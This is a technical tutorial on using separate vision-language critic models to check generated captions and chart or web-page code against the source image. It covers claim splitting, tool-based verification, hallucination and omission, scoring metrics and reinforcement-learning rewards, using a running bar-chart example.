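# Checking a Model's Output Against the Input Image with a Separate Critic Model

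## What a visual critic is and what it checks

A visual critic is a model that compares another model's output with the image it was produced from and reports where the two disagree. The model being checked is called the generator, and the image is called the source image. Both models are usually vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. Many papers call the critic a verifier, a judge or a reward model. Critics are needed because generators often produce text that sounds right but is wrong. In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), people checked 1,187 chart captions from the models of that time and found at least one factual error in 82 percent of them.

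Suppose a generator receives a bar chart of a shop's monthly sales, with one bar for each month from January to April. The March bar reaches 40, the vertical axis is labeled "Bicycles sold", and the legend has a single entry, "2025". The generator has to write plotting code that redraws the chart, and also describe the chart in words. It makes the same mistakes in both tasks. It gives the March value as 60 and adds a second legend entry, "2024". It also omits the axis label, so the redrawn chart has a bare vertical axis and the description never mentions what the bars count.

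Handing this output to a second model makes sense if checking an answer is easier than producing it, a premise known as the asymmetry of verification. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) build on this premise in *Learning Only with Images*, since judging whether a redrawn chart matches the original is much easier than writing the code that redraws it. Equations have the same property, because anyone can substitute a proposed solution back in. However, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Verification Mirage* that checking an answer about an image may mean repeating nearly all of the looking that produced it.

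### Text with image, and image with image

To check the description, the critic receives the source image and the text. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this task, defines it as finding the errors in a caption that misrepresent the image. The plainest thing a critic can return is a yes or a no for each sentence. ChartVE, the critic that Huang and colleagues built, takes a chart and one sentence and answers the question "Does the image entail this statement". It turns the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

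s = e^(score for yes) / (e^(score for yes) + e^(score for no))

The whole caption then gets the score of its worst sentence. If ChartVE works as intended, "The March bar reaches 60" scores near 0, so the caption does too, however good the other sentences are.

A single low number does not show what is wrong, so other critics return a list of faults. For each fault, the detector in *Beyond Seeing* (2026) reports the type (object, attribute or relationship), the offending words, the severity and a short reason. If it finds no faults, it returns a fixed phrase.

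Code has to be run before the critic can check it. The critic then compares the resulting picture, called the rendered output, with the source image. Chen and colleagues run chart code in Python and open web pages in a browser to take a screenshot. Code that crashes produces a failure signal instead of a picture. A separate model then describes the differences in ordinary language. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a critic specifically for this comparison in *Visual-ERM*. It receives the original and generated pictures, but not the code, and returns a structured list of errors, each with a category, a severity from 1 to 3, a location and a description.

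Applied to the bicycle chart, the two list formats would give roughly the following.

| Fault | Description against source image (*Beyond Seeing* format) | Redrawn chart against source image (*Visual-ERM* format) |
|---|---|---|
| March bar at 60, not 40 | Attribute error, evidence "60" | Data error at the March bar |
| Invented legend entry | Object error, evidence "2024" | Text error in the legend |
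| Missing axis label | Nothing to mark | Text error at the vertical axis, severity 2 |

The gap in the last row comes from the format. All the types in *Beyond Seeing* apply to claims the text makes, so none of them covers a label the text leaves out.

A critic can sometimes check code without rendering it. *An Online Reference-Free Evaluation Framework for Flowchart Image-to-Code Generation* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2026) splits flowchart code into boxes and arrows and asks a VLM whether each one is visible in the source image. This compares text with an image, even though the generator wrote code. The method takes little compute and works on single elements, but it cannot catch faults that appear only when the code runs, such as overlapping labels.

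### Hallucination and omission

The invented legend entry and the wrong bar height are both hallucinations, meaning content in the output that the source image does not support. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for its collection of 20,000 annotated answers and descriptions, counting content that the image contradicts or fails to support. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that also includes contradictions of established knowledge, as when a model mistakes a picture of the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. Comparing the output with the source image mainly tests for hallucinations in the narrower sense.

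Even the narrow definition leaves some cases unclear, and how they are decided changes the error counts. Suppose the description adds that the shop sells mostly road bikes, which the chart neither confirms nor contradicts. Mickus and colleagues tell their annotators to mark this claim because the image cannot confirm it. The diagnostic benchmark in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a paper on training caption writers, would not mark it, because it counts a claim as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it. The two works also treat hedged wording differently. Mickus and colleagues leave phrases like "it looks like" unmarked and regard them as good behavior. *ClaimDiff-RL* treats hedging as an error whenever the image supports a definite claim, since a generator under training could otherwise learn to avoid every penalty by being vague.

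The missing axis label is an omission, meaning content in the source image that the output should include but doesn't. Omissions get less attention than hallucinations. Mickus and colleagues explicitly exclude them because they measure whether the output is true, not whether it is complete. But a check that ignores omissions is easy to pass. Huang and colleagues point out that a caption-correction system could reach a zero error rate by deleting every word. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that omission is the more common failure when screenshots of dense pages are turned into web pages. Its running example is a generated page that is missing its Buy button.

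A redrawn chart should contain everything in the original, but what a description should contain is a matter of judgment. Nobody expects a caption to mention the tick marks, but reasonable people could disagree about whether it should mention the axis label.

### How a critic differs from other checks

In self-verification, the same model generates an answer and checks it. Jin and colleagues set this up by freezing the model's answer and then asking the same model, in a fresh context, whether it is correct. Nguyen and colleagues call this circular and recommend a separate model, but the evidence that separation helps is mixed. Jin and colleagues found that all six of their models, working on medical images, accepted their own wrong answers more readily than wrong answers from other models. Nguyen and colleagues' flowchart tests show no clear effect in the runs where a model checked its own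 code. Claude Sonnet 4.0 wrongly confirmed elements at a rate of 5.4 percent on its own code and between 3.8 and 6.4 percent on code from three other models. A model may be less likely to repeat its original mistake when it is asked whether one particular arrow exists.

Critics also differ in how separate they are from the generator. Liu and colleagues made their critic by further training Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open VLM, and that same Qwen model is the generator in most of their experiments. The further training gave the critic different weights, but the two models may well share some blind spots.

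A reference-based metric compares the output with a known correct answer and may not use the source image at all. For the redrawn chart, such a metric could count the edits needed to turn the generator's code into the code that made the original. For captions, the survey by Chen, Min and colleagues describes a test called CC-Eval, which extracts the objects a caption mentions and looks them up in a list that annotators made for the image. These metrics suit benchmarks but can't be used on a new input because, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, the correct code is what the system is supposed to produce. They can also give a good answer a low score, since two quite different programs may draw the same bars. A critic that compares pictures avoids both problems. So does embedding similarity, which scores how alike two images are according to an image encoder, but the score alone can't be used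 to identify the March bar.

Some critics use a reference without assuming it is correct. The critic in *ClaimDiff-RL* receives the image, the generator's caption and a second caption written by a strong model. It lists the points on which the captions differ, then checks each point against the image. The verdict may favor either caption, both or neither. The second caption suggests what to check, including details that the generator's caption may have omitted.

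A visual critic compares a model's output with a particular source image to find what differs. It differs in this way from the discriminator in older adversarial image generators, a network trained alongside the generator to tell real images from generated ones. A basic discriminator checks only whether a picture looks real, so the redrawn bicycle chart could easily pass, since a March bar at 60 is plausible.

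### The critic's own errors

A critic can be wrong in two ways. If the model reads the January bar of the bicycle chart correctly and the March bar incorrectly, the critic can reject the January reading or accept the March one.

| | The detail is right | The detail is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic accepts it** | Correct acceptance: the January bar passes | False acceptance: the March bar passes at 60 |
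| **Critic reports an error** | False alarm: the critic flags the January bar | Error caught: the critic flags the March bar |

Which mistake matters more depends on how the critic is used. Nguyen and colleagues worry most about false acceptance, because their system monitors live document processing, where an accepted error goes unnoticed. When the generator revises its output in response to the critic, false alarms are also harmful because they can lead it to change something that was correct.

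The term "false positive" can mislead because papers use it for both kinds of critic mistake. Jin and colleagues count an acceptance as a positive, so their false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. Liu and colleagues count a reported error as a positive, so their false positive is a report of a discrepancy that does not exist. Nguyen and colleagues use the term in two senses in the same paper, first for an invented flowchart element and later for the verifier's mistaken approval of such an element.

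The usual measures of accuracy have the same ambiguity. Precision is the share of positive calls that are right. Recall is the share of true cases that the critic finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Suppose a critic compares the redrawn bicycle chart with the original at 20 points, three of which are wrong. It reports four errors, of which two are real (the March bar and the extra legend entry) and two are false alarms. It misses the third error, the axis label.

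If a reported error is the positive call, precision is 2 out of 4, recall is 2 out of 3, and F1 is 0.57. If acceptance is the positive call, the same critic accepted 16 points, 15 of them correct, out of 17 correct points in total. That gives a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.88, and an F1 of 0.91. An F1 score is nearly meaningless unless the reader knows which call counted as positive, and scores from papers that made different choices should not be ranked together.

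Precision and recall can also measure the generator's performance. Nguyen and colleagues define precision as the share of generated elements that the verifier can find in the source image, and recall as the share of text strings in the source image that appear in the generated code. The invented legend entry therefore lowers the generator's precision, and the missing axis label its recall.

### Rewards, groups and pairs

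The critic's verdict can be used to train the generator as well as to guide a revision. In reinforcement learning, each of the generator's attempts receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. A critic can supply the reward by scoring an attempt higher when it reports fewer and milder errors.

A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For one input, the generator produces several attempts, eight per image in both *Visual-ERM* and *ClaimDiff-RL*. Each attempt is then measured against its own group. As Chen and colleagues give the formula, the advantage of attempt i is

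A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four attempts at the bicycle chart receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean reward is 0.6 and the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training raises the probability of the first two attempts and lowers that of the other two. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain from shifting the probability of an attempt, and a penalty discourages the generator from moving too far from a reference copy of itself. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so it doesn't need the extra network that PPO, an earlier method, trains to estimate the expected reward.

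Under this formula, a critic that is too harsh and takes 0.2 off every attempt doesn't change the advantages, because the group average also falls by 0.2. An inconsistent critic does more harm. If it catches the wrong March bar in some attempts and misses it in others, the attempts where it missed the error score higher than the rest, and training reinforces them.

Preference pairs are a simpler way to use the verdict. A pair consists of a better and a worse output for the same input, and training teaches the generator to favor the better one. For example, two descriptions of the bicycle chart might be identical except that one puts March at 40 and the other at 60. A critic can pick the better of two existing outputs or help to create a better one. In *Beyond Seeing*, a model uses the detector's report to rewrite the faulty answer, and the rewrite becomes the preferred output in the pair.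 The model's instructions include a warning that the detector's tags may be wrong and that it should follow the image if the two conflict.

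## Testing a description claim by claim

A critic can check a description by splitting it into claims, each small enough to be true or false of the image by itself. For each claim, the critic chooses a test, gathers evidence from the image, and decides whether the claim holds. It then combines the verdicts.

Suppose the generator describes the bicycle chart like this: "The chart has one bar for each month from January to April. The March bar reaches 60. The legend lists 2024 and 2025, so the chart appears to compare two years." A perfect critic would produce something like the following.

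| Claim | Test | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is one bar for each month from January to April | Detect the bars and read their labels | Four bars, January to April | Supported |
| The March bar reaches 60 | Ask a VLM how high the bar is | 40 | Wrong |
| The legend lists 2024 | Read the text in the legend | "2025" only | Wrong |
| The legend lists 2025 | Read the text in the legend | "2025" | Supported |
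| The chart compares two years | Check whether the supported claims imply it | Only one year is supported | Does not follow |

The argument for splitting a description into claims is that a checker that judges the whole text at once can miss a single error among correct content. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) makes this argument for text checked against other text, and there is some evidence that it holds for images. When Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the splitting step from their system in *OmniHallu*, its macro-F1 on image descriptions fell from 82.95 to 75.02. Macro-F1 here is the average of two F1 scores, one that counts reported errors as positives and one that counts accepted claims as positives. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because a single verdict on a description with both correct and incorrect claims must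 be wrong about some of them.

### Splitting the text

A language model usually splits the description into claims, and its instructions affect what the critic checks. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on image captioning, has the model break down every part of a caption, so that "He is tall, thin, and pale" becomes three propositions. That works for a list of adjectives, but it would work badly for "The March bar reaches 60" if the model produced "There is a March bar" and "A bar reaches 60". Both pieces would be true if the April bar reached 60 and the March bar did not, so the critic would miss the error. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) guards against this by keeping the subject, verb and object together when they form one event, and by leaving a clause whole if splitting would distort it. Its prompt also has the VLM judge the pieces together, as connected parts of one statement.

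The splitting rules in *IntroConformal* (2026) turn any hedged claim into a direct assertion, so "appears to compare two years" becomes "compares two years". Researchers disagree about whether hedged wording should be penalized, but this rule removes the hedge before the critic sees the image, so the critic can't take it into account and checks a stronger claim than the generator made. The rules also drop interpretive phrases such as "a serene backdrop", which no image could confirm.

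A splitter can also correct an error that the critic is supposed to find. If a description says "five bars, one for each month from January to April", a language model may well write "four bars" in its list of claims, and the critic will then approve something the generator never wrote. *Decomposed Entailment* prevents this by copying claims word for word. But exact copying conflicts with another sensible rule, in *IntroConformal*, which is to replace pronouns so that each claim makes sense alone. A critic can't test "It reaches 60", for example, without knowing what "it" is.

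Yang and colleagues measured how many claims are lost in extraction by comparing the claims GPT-4.1 extracted with claims written by people, using 300 samples. Coverage averaged 0.92 across images, video and audio, and 0.96 for images alone. Their image descriptions contain 4.2 claims on average, so even at 0.96, about one description in six would lose a claim if the losses are spread evenly. No later step checks a lost claim, so if it is wrong, the critic has in effect accepted it. Merging claims can instead cause the critic to reject correct ones. If the legend lists only one of the two years, "The legend lists 2024 and 2025" is false as a single claim, and the critic flags the correct year along with the invented one.

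### Matching claims to evidence

*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes UNIHD, an early system of this kind built on GPT-4V and Gemini, two leading VLMs of the time. For each claim, the VLM writes queries for up to four tools, or "none" where it needs no tool. An object detector called Grounding DINO takes the names of objects and returns boxes around any it finds. A text reader extracts writing from the image, and a web search looks up facts about the world. The fourth tool is the VLM itself, which answers questions about attributes such as color, position and action. To check a claim about an athlete's uniform, for example, the system asks the VLM what color the uniform of the athlete on the right is. It also sends the words "athlete" and "uniform" to the detector, which returns coordinates for two of each. The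 VLM then receives the image, the claims and all the evidence in one prompt, labels each claim as hallucinated or not, and gives a reason.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested UNIHD on their own benchmark, MHaluBench, whose image-to-text part contains 200 captions and 200 answers to questions about images. With GPT-4V, UNIHD reached a macro-F1 of 81.63 on individual claims. GPT-4V without the tools scored 79.08 with two worked examples in its prompt and 74.97 with none, so the tools added less than the examples did. The tools helped most with text in the image and facts about the world. They hardly helped with attributes, which is unsurprising because the tool for attributes is the same VLM that gives the verdict.

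In one reported failure, a tool returned wrong evidence and the VLM relied on it. In another, the evidence was right but GPT-4V kept its original judgment. The second seems more serious for this type of method, because better tools would not fix it. The tests started from claims prepared in advance, so the scores leave out any errors made in splitting a description into claims.

In the bicycle chart example, UNIHD should easily catch the invented "2024", since the text reader would find only "2025" in the legend. The March bar's value is harder to check because none of the tools measures bar heights. The VLM has to judge it, and VLMs misread charts. *Losing the Plot* (2025), a study of how VLMs handle damaged charts, lists invented values among the common errors and shows a VLM attempting to answer from a chart that people can barely read. A VLM that does this as the verifier could confirm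 the 60 by repeating the generator's mistake.

OmniHallu assigns claims to different models by type. Claims that an object exists go to a newer version of Grounding DINO. Claims about attributes, relations and events go to three VLMs (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL2.5-78B and GPT-4.1), which judge each claim independently and vote with equal weight. GPT-5.2 then receives the vote result and each model's evidence and confidence, and produces the final label with an explanation.

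Yang and colleagues tested OmniHallu on a benchmark of 10,000 image, video and audio samples. On image descriptions, it found 81.34 percent of the hallucinated claims, and 84.65 percent of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. The images described are photographs, so the results may not carry over to charts. The benchmark is also cleaner than ordinary model output, because the team kept only samples on which three annotators fully agreed and discarded 24.3 percent.

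On images, OmniHallu's advantage over UNIHD seems to come from its stronger model and not from its new design. OmniHallu scored a macro-F1 of 82.95 with GPT-5.2 making the final decision, while UNIHD, running on GPT-4.1, scored 78.88 on the same task. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for OmniHallu's final decision instead, its score dropped to 78.44, slightly below UNIHD's.

Adding verifiers raised the score from 77.62 with one to 80.54 with two and 82.95 with three. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote cannot correct an error that all the models share. They also examined 50 misclassified cases for each task. For images, most of the errors involved small or largely hidden objects or subtle differences in attributes, and the detector often missed small objects. Claims about relations were the hardest to check, and claims about objects were the easiest.

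This checking costs about 12 cents per sample, compared with 2 cents for asking GPT-4.1 once. A small trained verifier can handle the clear cases and pass the rest on, which lowers the cost to about 5 cents with a modest loss of accuracy.

### Asking a detector more than once

An object detector's score measures how well a region matches a phrase, not the probability that the object is there. The score also changes with the wording. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by querying the detector four times for each object. For a bench, the queries are "bench", "a photo of bench", "an image containing bench" and "bench in the scene". If the bench is in the image, all four should produce reasonably high scores and point to the same place.

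The semantic score is the average of the best score from each query. The spatial score is

S_spatial = ρ × u × d

To find ρ, the method takes the best box from each query and links any two whose shared area is at least half of their combined area. The largest linked group is the candidate object, and ρ is the share of the four boxes that belong to it. The second factor, u, is the average overlap within the group, set to 1/4 if the group has only one box. The third, d, measures how clearly the best box beats the runner-up, averaged over the queries in the group. It is 0.5 for a tie and approaches 1 for a clear win. The final score is the geometric mean of the two parts:

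S = √(S_semantic × S_spatial)

Two hypothetical photographs show the bicycle shop, one with a bench outside and one without. In both, d is 0.7 and the best detector scores average 0.5, so the detector scores alone could not separate the two. In the photograph with the bench, three of the four boxes overlap, with an average overlap of 0.8. The spatial score is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the final score is 0.46. In the photograph without the bench, the four boxes are in different places, so the spatial score is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.04, and the final score is 0.15.

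In practice the spatial check matters less than this example suggests. Ren and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open VLM, describe 500 photographs, then deleted low-scoring objects from the descriptions. The share of sentences mentioning an absent object fell from 49.4 to 32.8 percent with the spatial check, and to 33.0 percent when they only averaged the four detector scores. The spatial check made a little more difference to the share of object mentions that were hallucinated, lowering it from 8.82 to 8.22 percent.

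They also deleted the same number of objects at random, which reduced the share of sentences that mentioned an absent object to 43.4 percent. More than a third of the improvement therefore came from mentioning fewer objects. The method also deleted true objects. It rejected 464 claims, although only 373 of the 1,531 claims with a clear label were hallucinated.

The method finds claims by looking up words in a fixed list of object categories and their synonyms, so the detector never checks an object that isn't on the list. Repeated objects, such as four similar bars in a chart, are also a problem because the four queries may match different real examples and make a true claim look doubtful. Even if the method confirmed that the chart has a March bar, it would not check the bar's height.

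### Deciding and combining

The simplest way to get a verdict is to ask a VLM directly, as ChartVE does. *A Glance Is All You Need* uses the question "True or False?" and converts the probabilities of the two answers into a hallucination score:

h = −log(max(p_true − p_false, ε))

where ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the logarithm defined. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, h is 0.22. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, h is 2.30. When "False" is the likelier answer, h becomes very large. The method keeps claims whose score is below a threshold, and a stricter threshold means fewer false acceptances and more false alarms.

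Some claims can't be judged true or false from the image. *Atomic Visual Entailment* includes a "neutral" label, which would suit the claim that the shop sells mostly road bikes. UNIHD has only two labels, so it must classify such a claim as either hallucinated or not.

The critic then has to turn several verdicts into one. Chen, Wang and colleagues count the whole response as hallucinated if any claim in it is hallucinated. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, instead have GPT-4o turn an explanation into yes/no questions about the image, worded so that "yes" confirms a detail. The score is the fraction of questions that a VLM answers with "yes". The bicycle description makes four claims about what is visible, two of which are right, so it fails under the first rule and scores 0.5 under the second.

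The more claims a correct description contains, the more likely the strict rule is to reject it. With GPT-4V, UNIHD accepted 77.74 percent of the correct claims in MHaluBench. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept a correct description with four claims only 37 percent of the time (0.7774⁴). Mistakes probably cluster, which would make the real figure higher. But the effect still appears in the results of Chen, Wang and colleagues, where UNIHD accepted only 70.77 percent of correct text segments, which can contain several claims.

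He and colleagues had three experts examine 210 questions generated from 100 explanations. The experts judged 95.2 percent of the questions to be properly grounded in the explanation and the image, and 95.0 percent of the verifier's answers to be correct. The second figure is much higher than the macro-F1 scores in the low 80s for UNIHD and OmniHallu, but it is hard to compare with them because it combines true and false details. If most of the details were true, a verifier that always answered "yes" would also do well. The figure also leaves out details that never became questions.

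Agreement on whole explanations was only moderate. In a separate sample of 100, the kappa between the automatic score and each of two experts was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts agreed with each other at 0.68. The combination rule probably explains part of the gap. He and colleagues counted a score of 0.5 or more as faithful, but they told the experts to reject any explanation with an incorrect detail. With about two questions per explanation, one right detail and one wrong one give exactly 0.5, so the explanation counts as faithful even though the experts should reject it.

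### Grounding the text in pixels

In *Seeing is Believing*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) don't split the description into claims, partly because mistakes in splitting carry through to the verdict. Their model, VBackChecker, takes a whole description of something in the image and either outputs a mask covering the pixels it refers to or, if it can't, rejects the description and explains why. For two signs described as "one near the fence and one under the tree", its explanation was that the second sign was near the tree, not under it.

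A mask is useful evidence because a person can quickly see which part of the image the model matched to the text. However, the model can mark something that fits only part of the description. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier grounding model that was asked for a person in white and accepted an image of a person in black near a white wall. "The March bar, which reaches 60" could lead to the same mistake, since the image does contain a March bar and only the number is wrong.

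VBackChecker was tested on 3,000 descriptions written by 18 VLMs and labeled by people. The descriptions average 16 words and contain many details. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that each method classified correctly.

| Method | Hallucinated descriptions | Correct descriptions | All descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBackChecker | 64.1 | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 31.4 | 93.9 | 63.9 |
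| GPT-4o, with an explanation | 53.8 | 81.6 | 68.3 |
| FaithScore | 75.3 | 44.6 | 59.3 |

None of these results is good, since guessing would get about half right. FaithScore is an older method that splits the text into small facts and asks a VLM about each. It catches the most hallucinations but rejects more than half of the correct descriptions, as one would expect if false alarms accumulate across claims. It also runs on weaker models than GPT-4o, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of this pattern is due to splitting.

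Learning to mark pixels seems to help. Without that part of the training, VBackChecker's accuracy was 57.3 percent. Long descriptions remain a problem. Accuracy was 67.3 percent for descriptions of up to five words and 59.1 percent for those of more than 50, though it did not fall steadily as length increased.

### Inferences

The claim that the bicycle chart "compares two years" is a conclusion drawn from the legend, and a detector or text reader can check only the legend. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) divides the reasoning that VLMs write out before answering into perception steps, which report what is in the image, and reasoning steps, which build on earlier steps, and only the perception steps can be faithful or unfaithful to the image.

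Their judge is a VLM that first writes its own description of the image, then labels each step as perception or reasoning and decides whether the perception steps are faithful. On 300 samples, the best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a correlation of 0.93 with human annotators on the type of step but only 0.69 on faithfulness. Asking the judge to give reasons lowered the faithfulness correlation to 0.65, whereas GPT-4o did better in tests by Guo and colleagues when it had to give reasons.

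He and colleagues keep inferences out of their visual questions. Their prompt allows a question about whether a cyclist is wearing a helmet, but rules out asking whether the cyclist is worried about head injuries. They test the inference separately, using text alone. They hide the answer wherever it appears in the explanation, turn each possible answer into a sentence, and use a language model trained to judge entailment to estimate how strongly the explanation supports each sentence. The score is

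support for the chosen answer / total support for all the possible answers

In one example, a VLM must identify the time of day in a photograph. It answers "noon", citing a clock on a building and the shadows, but the right answer is "afternoon". The explanation supports "noon" at 0.98, "afternoon" at 0.72 and "morning" at 0.01, for a score of about 0.57. The score is low because the explanation mentions the clock but not the time it shows, which would have settled the question.

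This test doesn't use the image, so it can't replace the visual one. If the legend is wrongly described as listing 2024 and 2025, "The chart compares two years" still reasonably follows. A critic therefore needs to check the premises against the image, then check whether the conclusion follows from the premises that pass. The second check matters even when all the premises are true, and Uppaal and colleagues show a case in which a VLM described the image faithfully but still reached the wrong answer.

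Some claims also depend on knowledge from outside the image. The survey by Chen, Min and colleagues gives the example of a model that describes lungs affected by COVID-19 as healthy in an X-ray. To catch that error, the critic needs information about what the disease looks like as well as an accurate reading of the X-ray. UNIHD's web search is meant to supply such knowledge.

### Omissions

Because every claim comes from the description, even a perfect splitter and verifier would miss the axis label that the bicycle description leaves out. Omissions can even improve the result, as Ren and colleagues showed with random deletions.

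To detect an omission, the critic needs another account of what the image contains, such as a second caption. *ClaimDiff-RL* uses a reference caption, and its diagnostic prompt marks any fact that appears only there as missing. The prompt doesn't include a step for checking those facts against the image, so a mistake in the reference caption can become a false report of an omission.

*ChartCap* (Lim, Ahn and Kim, 2025) evaluates a caption without a reference caption by regenerating the chart from it and measuring how similar the result is to the original. If the caption never says what the bars count, the redrawn chart has no label for its vertical axis, and comparing the two images shows the difference.

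## Comparing a rendered output with the source image

Redrawing a chart from its caption involves some guesswork, because a caption rarely settles every detail. Code settles nearly all of them. The generator writes code y, a renderer R draws it, and a scoring function S compares the drawing with the source image I:

score = S(R(y), I)

Besides charts and web pages, the loop works for tables written in Markdown and vector graphics written in SVG, a format that describes shapes as text. Liu and colleagues use one critic for charts, tables and SVG files.

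Because S receives only the two pictures, it accepts any program that draws the right picture, whether the program passes four values to a bar-chart function or draws four rectangles one by one. A text score compares y with a reference program, so it would give at least one of these programs a lower score.

Soselia, Saifullah and Zhou (2023), in *Learning UI-to-Code Reverse Generator using Visual Critic without Rendering*, measured how closely text-similarity scores track the pixel error between rendered web pages. BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared by two texts, had a rank correlation of 0.329. A variant that gives more weight to important HTML keywords and matches page elements and their attributes reached 0.764. Text comparison therefore tracks pixel error much more closely when it accounts for the code's structure.

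The common scores respond very differently to the same change. The table gives the likely effect of four changes to the bicycle chart. The last column assumes that the critic works as intended.

| Change | Edit distance on the code | Pixel comparison | Embedding similarity | VLM that sees both images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different code, same picture | Large | None | None | None |
| March bar at 60, not 40 | One character | Large if the axis rescales | Slight | Data error |
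| Axis label missing | 27 characters | Slight if the plot keeps its size | Slight | Text error |
| Plot shifted by a few pixels | A few characters | Large | Slight | None |

### Text scores

Edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Changing 40 to 60 takes one replacement, while deleting the command plt.ylabel("Bicycles sold") takes 27 deletions. Renaming a variable throughout the program could take more edits than both, although it doesn't change the picture.

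For tables, a common choice is tree edit distance similarity (TEDS). It treats the table as a tree, with rows as branches and cells as leaves, and counts the edits that turn one tree into the other:

TEDS = 1 − (edit distance between the trees) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

Changing the text in a cell adds between 0 and 1 to the edit distance, depending on how much of the text changes. Liu and colleagues show a table of geothermal projects with 60 cells in 10 rows, which makes a tree of about 70 nodes. The generated version swaps the project type and the country in one row, an error with the highest severity rating. By the formula, the swap lowers TEDS by less than 0.03. The generated table also gives a depth of 4.3 kilometers as "B.3", which lowers TEDS by about 0.005. Another of their failure cases is a faulty table that scored 0.92.

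A rule-based score can also compare the objects in a chart. *ChartEditor* (2025) computes the similarity between every generated object and every true object of the same type, then combines the results across types. Such a score should penalize the invented legend entry regardless of how the generator wrote the code. But it needs a list of the true objects, which a screenshot doesn't provide.

### Pixels

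The simplest pixel measure is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − q_i)²

Here p_i and q_i are the values of pixel i in the two images, and n is the number of pixels. The calculation takes little compute once the picture is rendered, but the result can be hard to interpret. If no other bar in the bicycle chart reaches 60, the plotting library will normally extend the vertical axis to fit the wrong March bar. This makes the other three bars shorter in the picture, so their pixels change even though their values are right. A correct chart shifted a few pixels to the left also produces errors along every edge.

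Soselia and colleagues also use intersection over union (IoU). They mark which pixels of each page contain something, then divide the area that both pages fill by the area that either one fills. This measures position and size but not color. In their tests, 59 volunteers compared original and redrawn pages side by side. One model had an IoU of 0.81 but an average color rating of 0.51 out of 1, while another had an IoU of 0.79 and a color rating of 0.83.

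The structural similarity index (SSIM) is less crude, since it compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows. But results in *IChart2Code* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggest that it can still miss a lot. Several models redrew 377 interactive charts. Code from GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-VL-Plus ran equally often, and their average SSIM was almost the same, at 0.608 and 0.615. But on a checklist of visual details written for each chart, GPT-5.4 mini scored 58.1 percent and Qwen3-VL-Plus 47.6 percent.

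### Embeddings

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embedding similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two such lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings of the two images point in the same direction. Small shifts matter less than in a pixel comparison, because encoders such as DINO and CLIP learn features that change little when a picture moves slightly. However, those features may also change little when a number in the picture is different.

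Liu and colleagues describe a redrawn bubble chart that had a DINO similarity above 0.99 even though its color bar, vertical axis and bubble positions were wrong. They argue that DINO mostly captures general appearance and meaning, so it gives too little weight to small differences that change the information in a chart. DINO also handles printed text poorly, which makes it especially unsuitable for tables. In their experiments, training with a DINO reward made the generator worse at tables than it was before.

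A stricter threshold probably wouldn't solve this. To reject the bubble chart, the threshold would have to be above 0.99, and a correct chart in a slightly different font might then fail too.

### A VLM that sees both images

A VLM can read the labels in both pictures, compare the values and explain the difference. The judge in *From Charts to Code* (2025) scores data, layout and chart type from 0 to 100, with a short reason for each score. Its instructions set the score to 0 for the wrong type of chart. They treat small numeric differences as minor errors if the trend stays the same, but a wrong trend as a fatal one. So the penalty for showing the March bar at 60 instead of 40 depends partly on the neighboring bars, which determine whether the error turns a fall into a rise.

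Liu and colleagues turn their critic's list of errors into a score by adding up the severities:

S = s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K

Here a lower total is better. If the critic gives the March bar a 3 and the legend entry and missing axis label a 2 each, the redrawn bicycle chart gets 7, while a perfect copy gets 0. Such a critic should find differences like those in one annotated pair from their benchmark. The original is a 3D bar chart with a separate color for each of four regions and values up to about 120. In the copy, the bars peak at about 90 and are all gold.

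Asking for separate judgments seems to work better than asking for one overall score. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had the same VLM judge 200 redrawn charts twice, once with a single score out of 100 for visual correctness and once with a checklist. The single score differed from the human score by 15.4 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for the checklist. The comparison favors the checklist, though, because the human score was the percentage of checklist items that people had marked as passed. People also wrote the checklists in advance, which nobody will have done for a new image.

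The judge made more mistakes about data than about appearance. Its precision when it passed an item was 0.94 for visual details but 0.77 for agreement with the chart's data, so people had failed nearly a quarter of the data items it passed. This is a problem because embedding similarity also misses wrong data.

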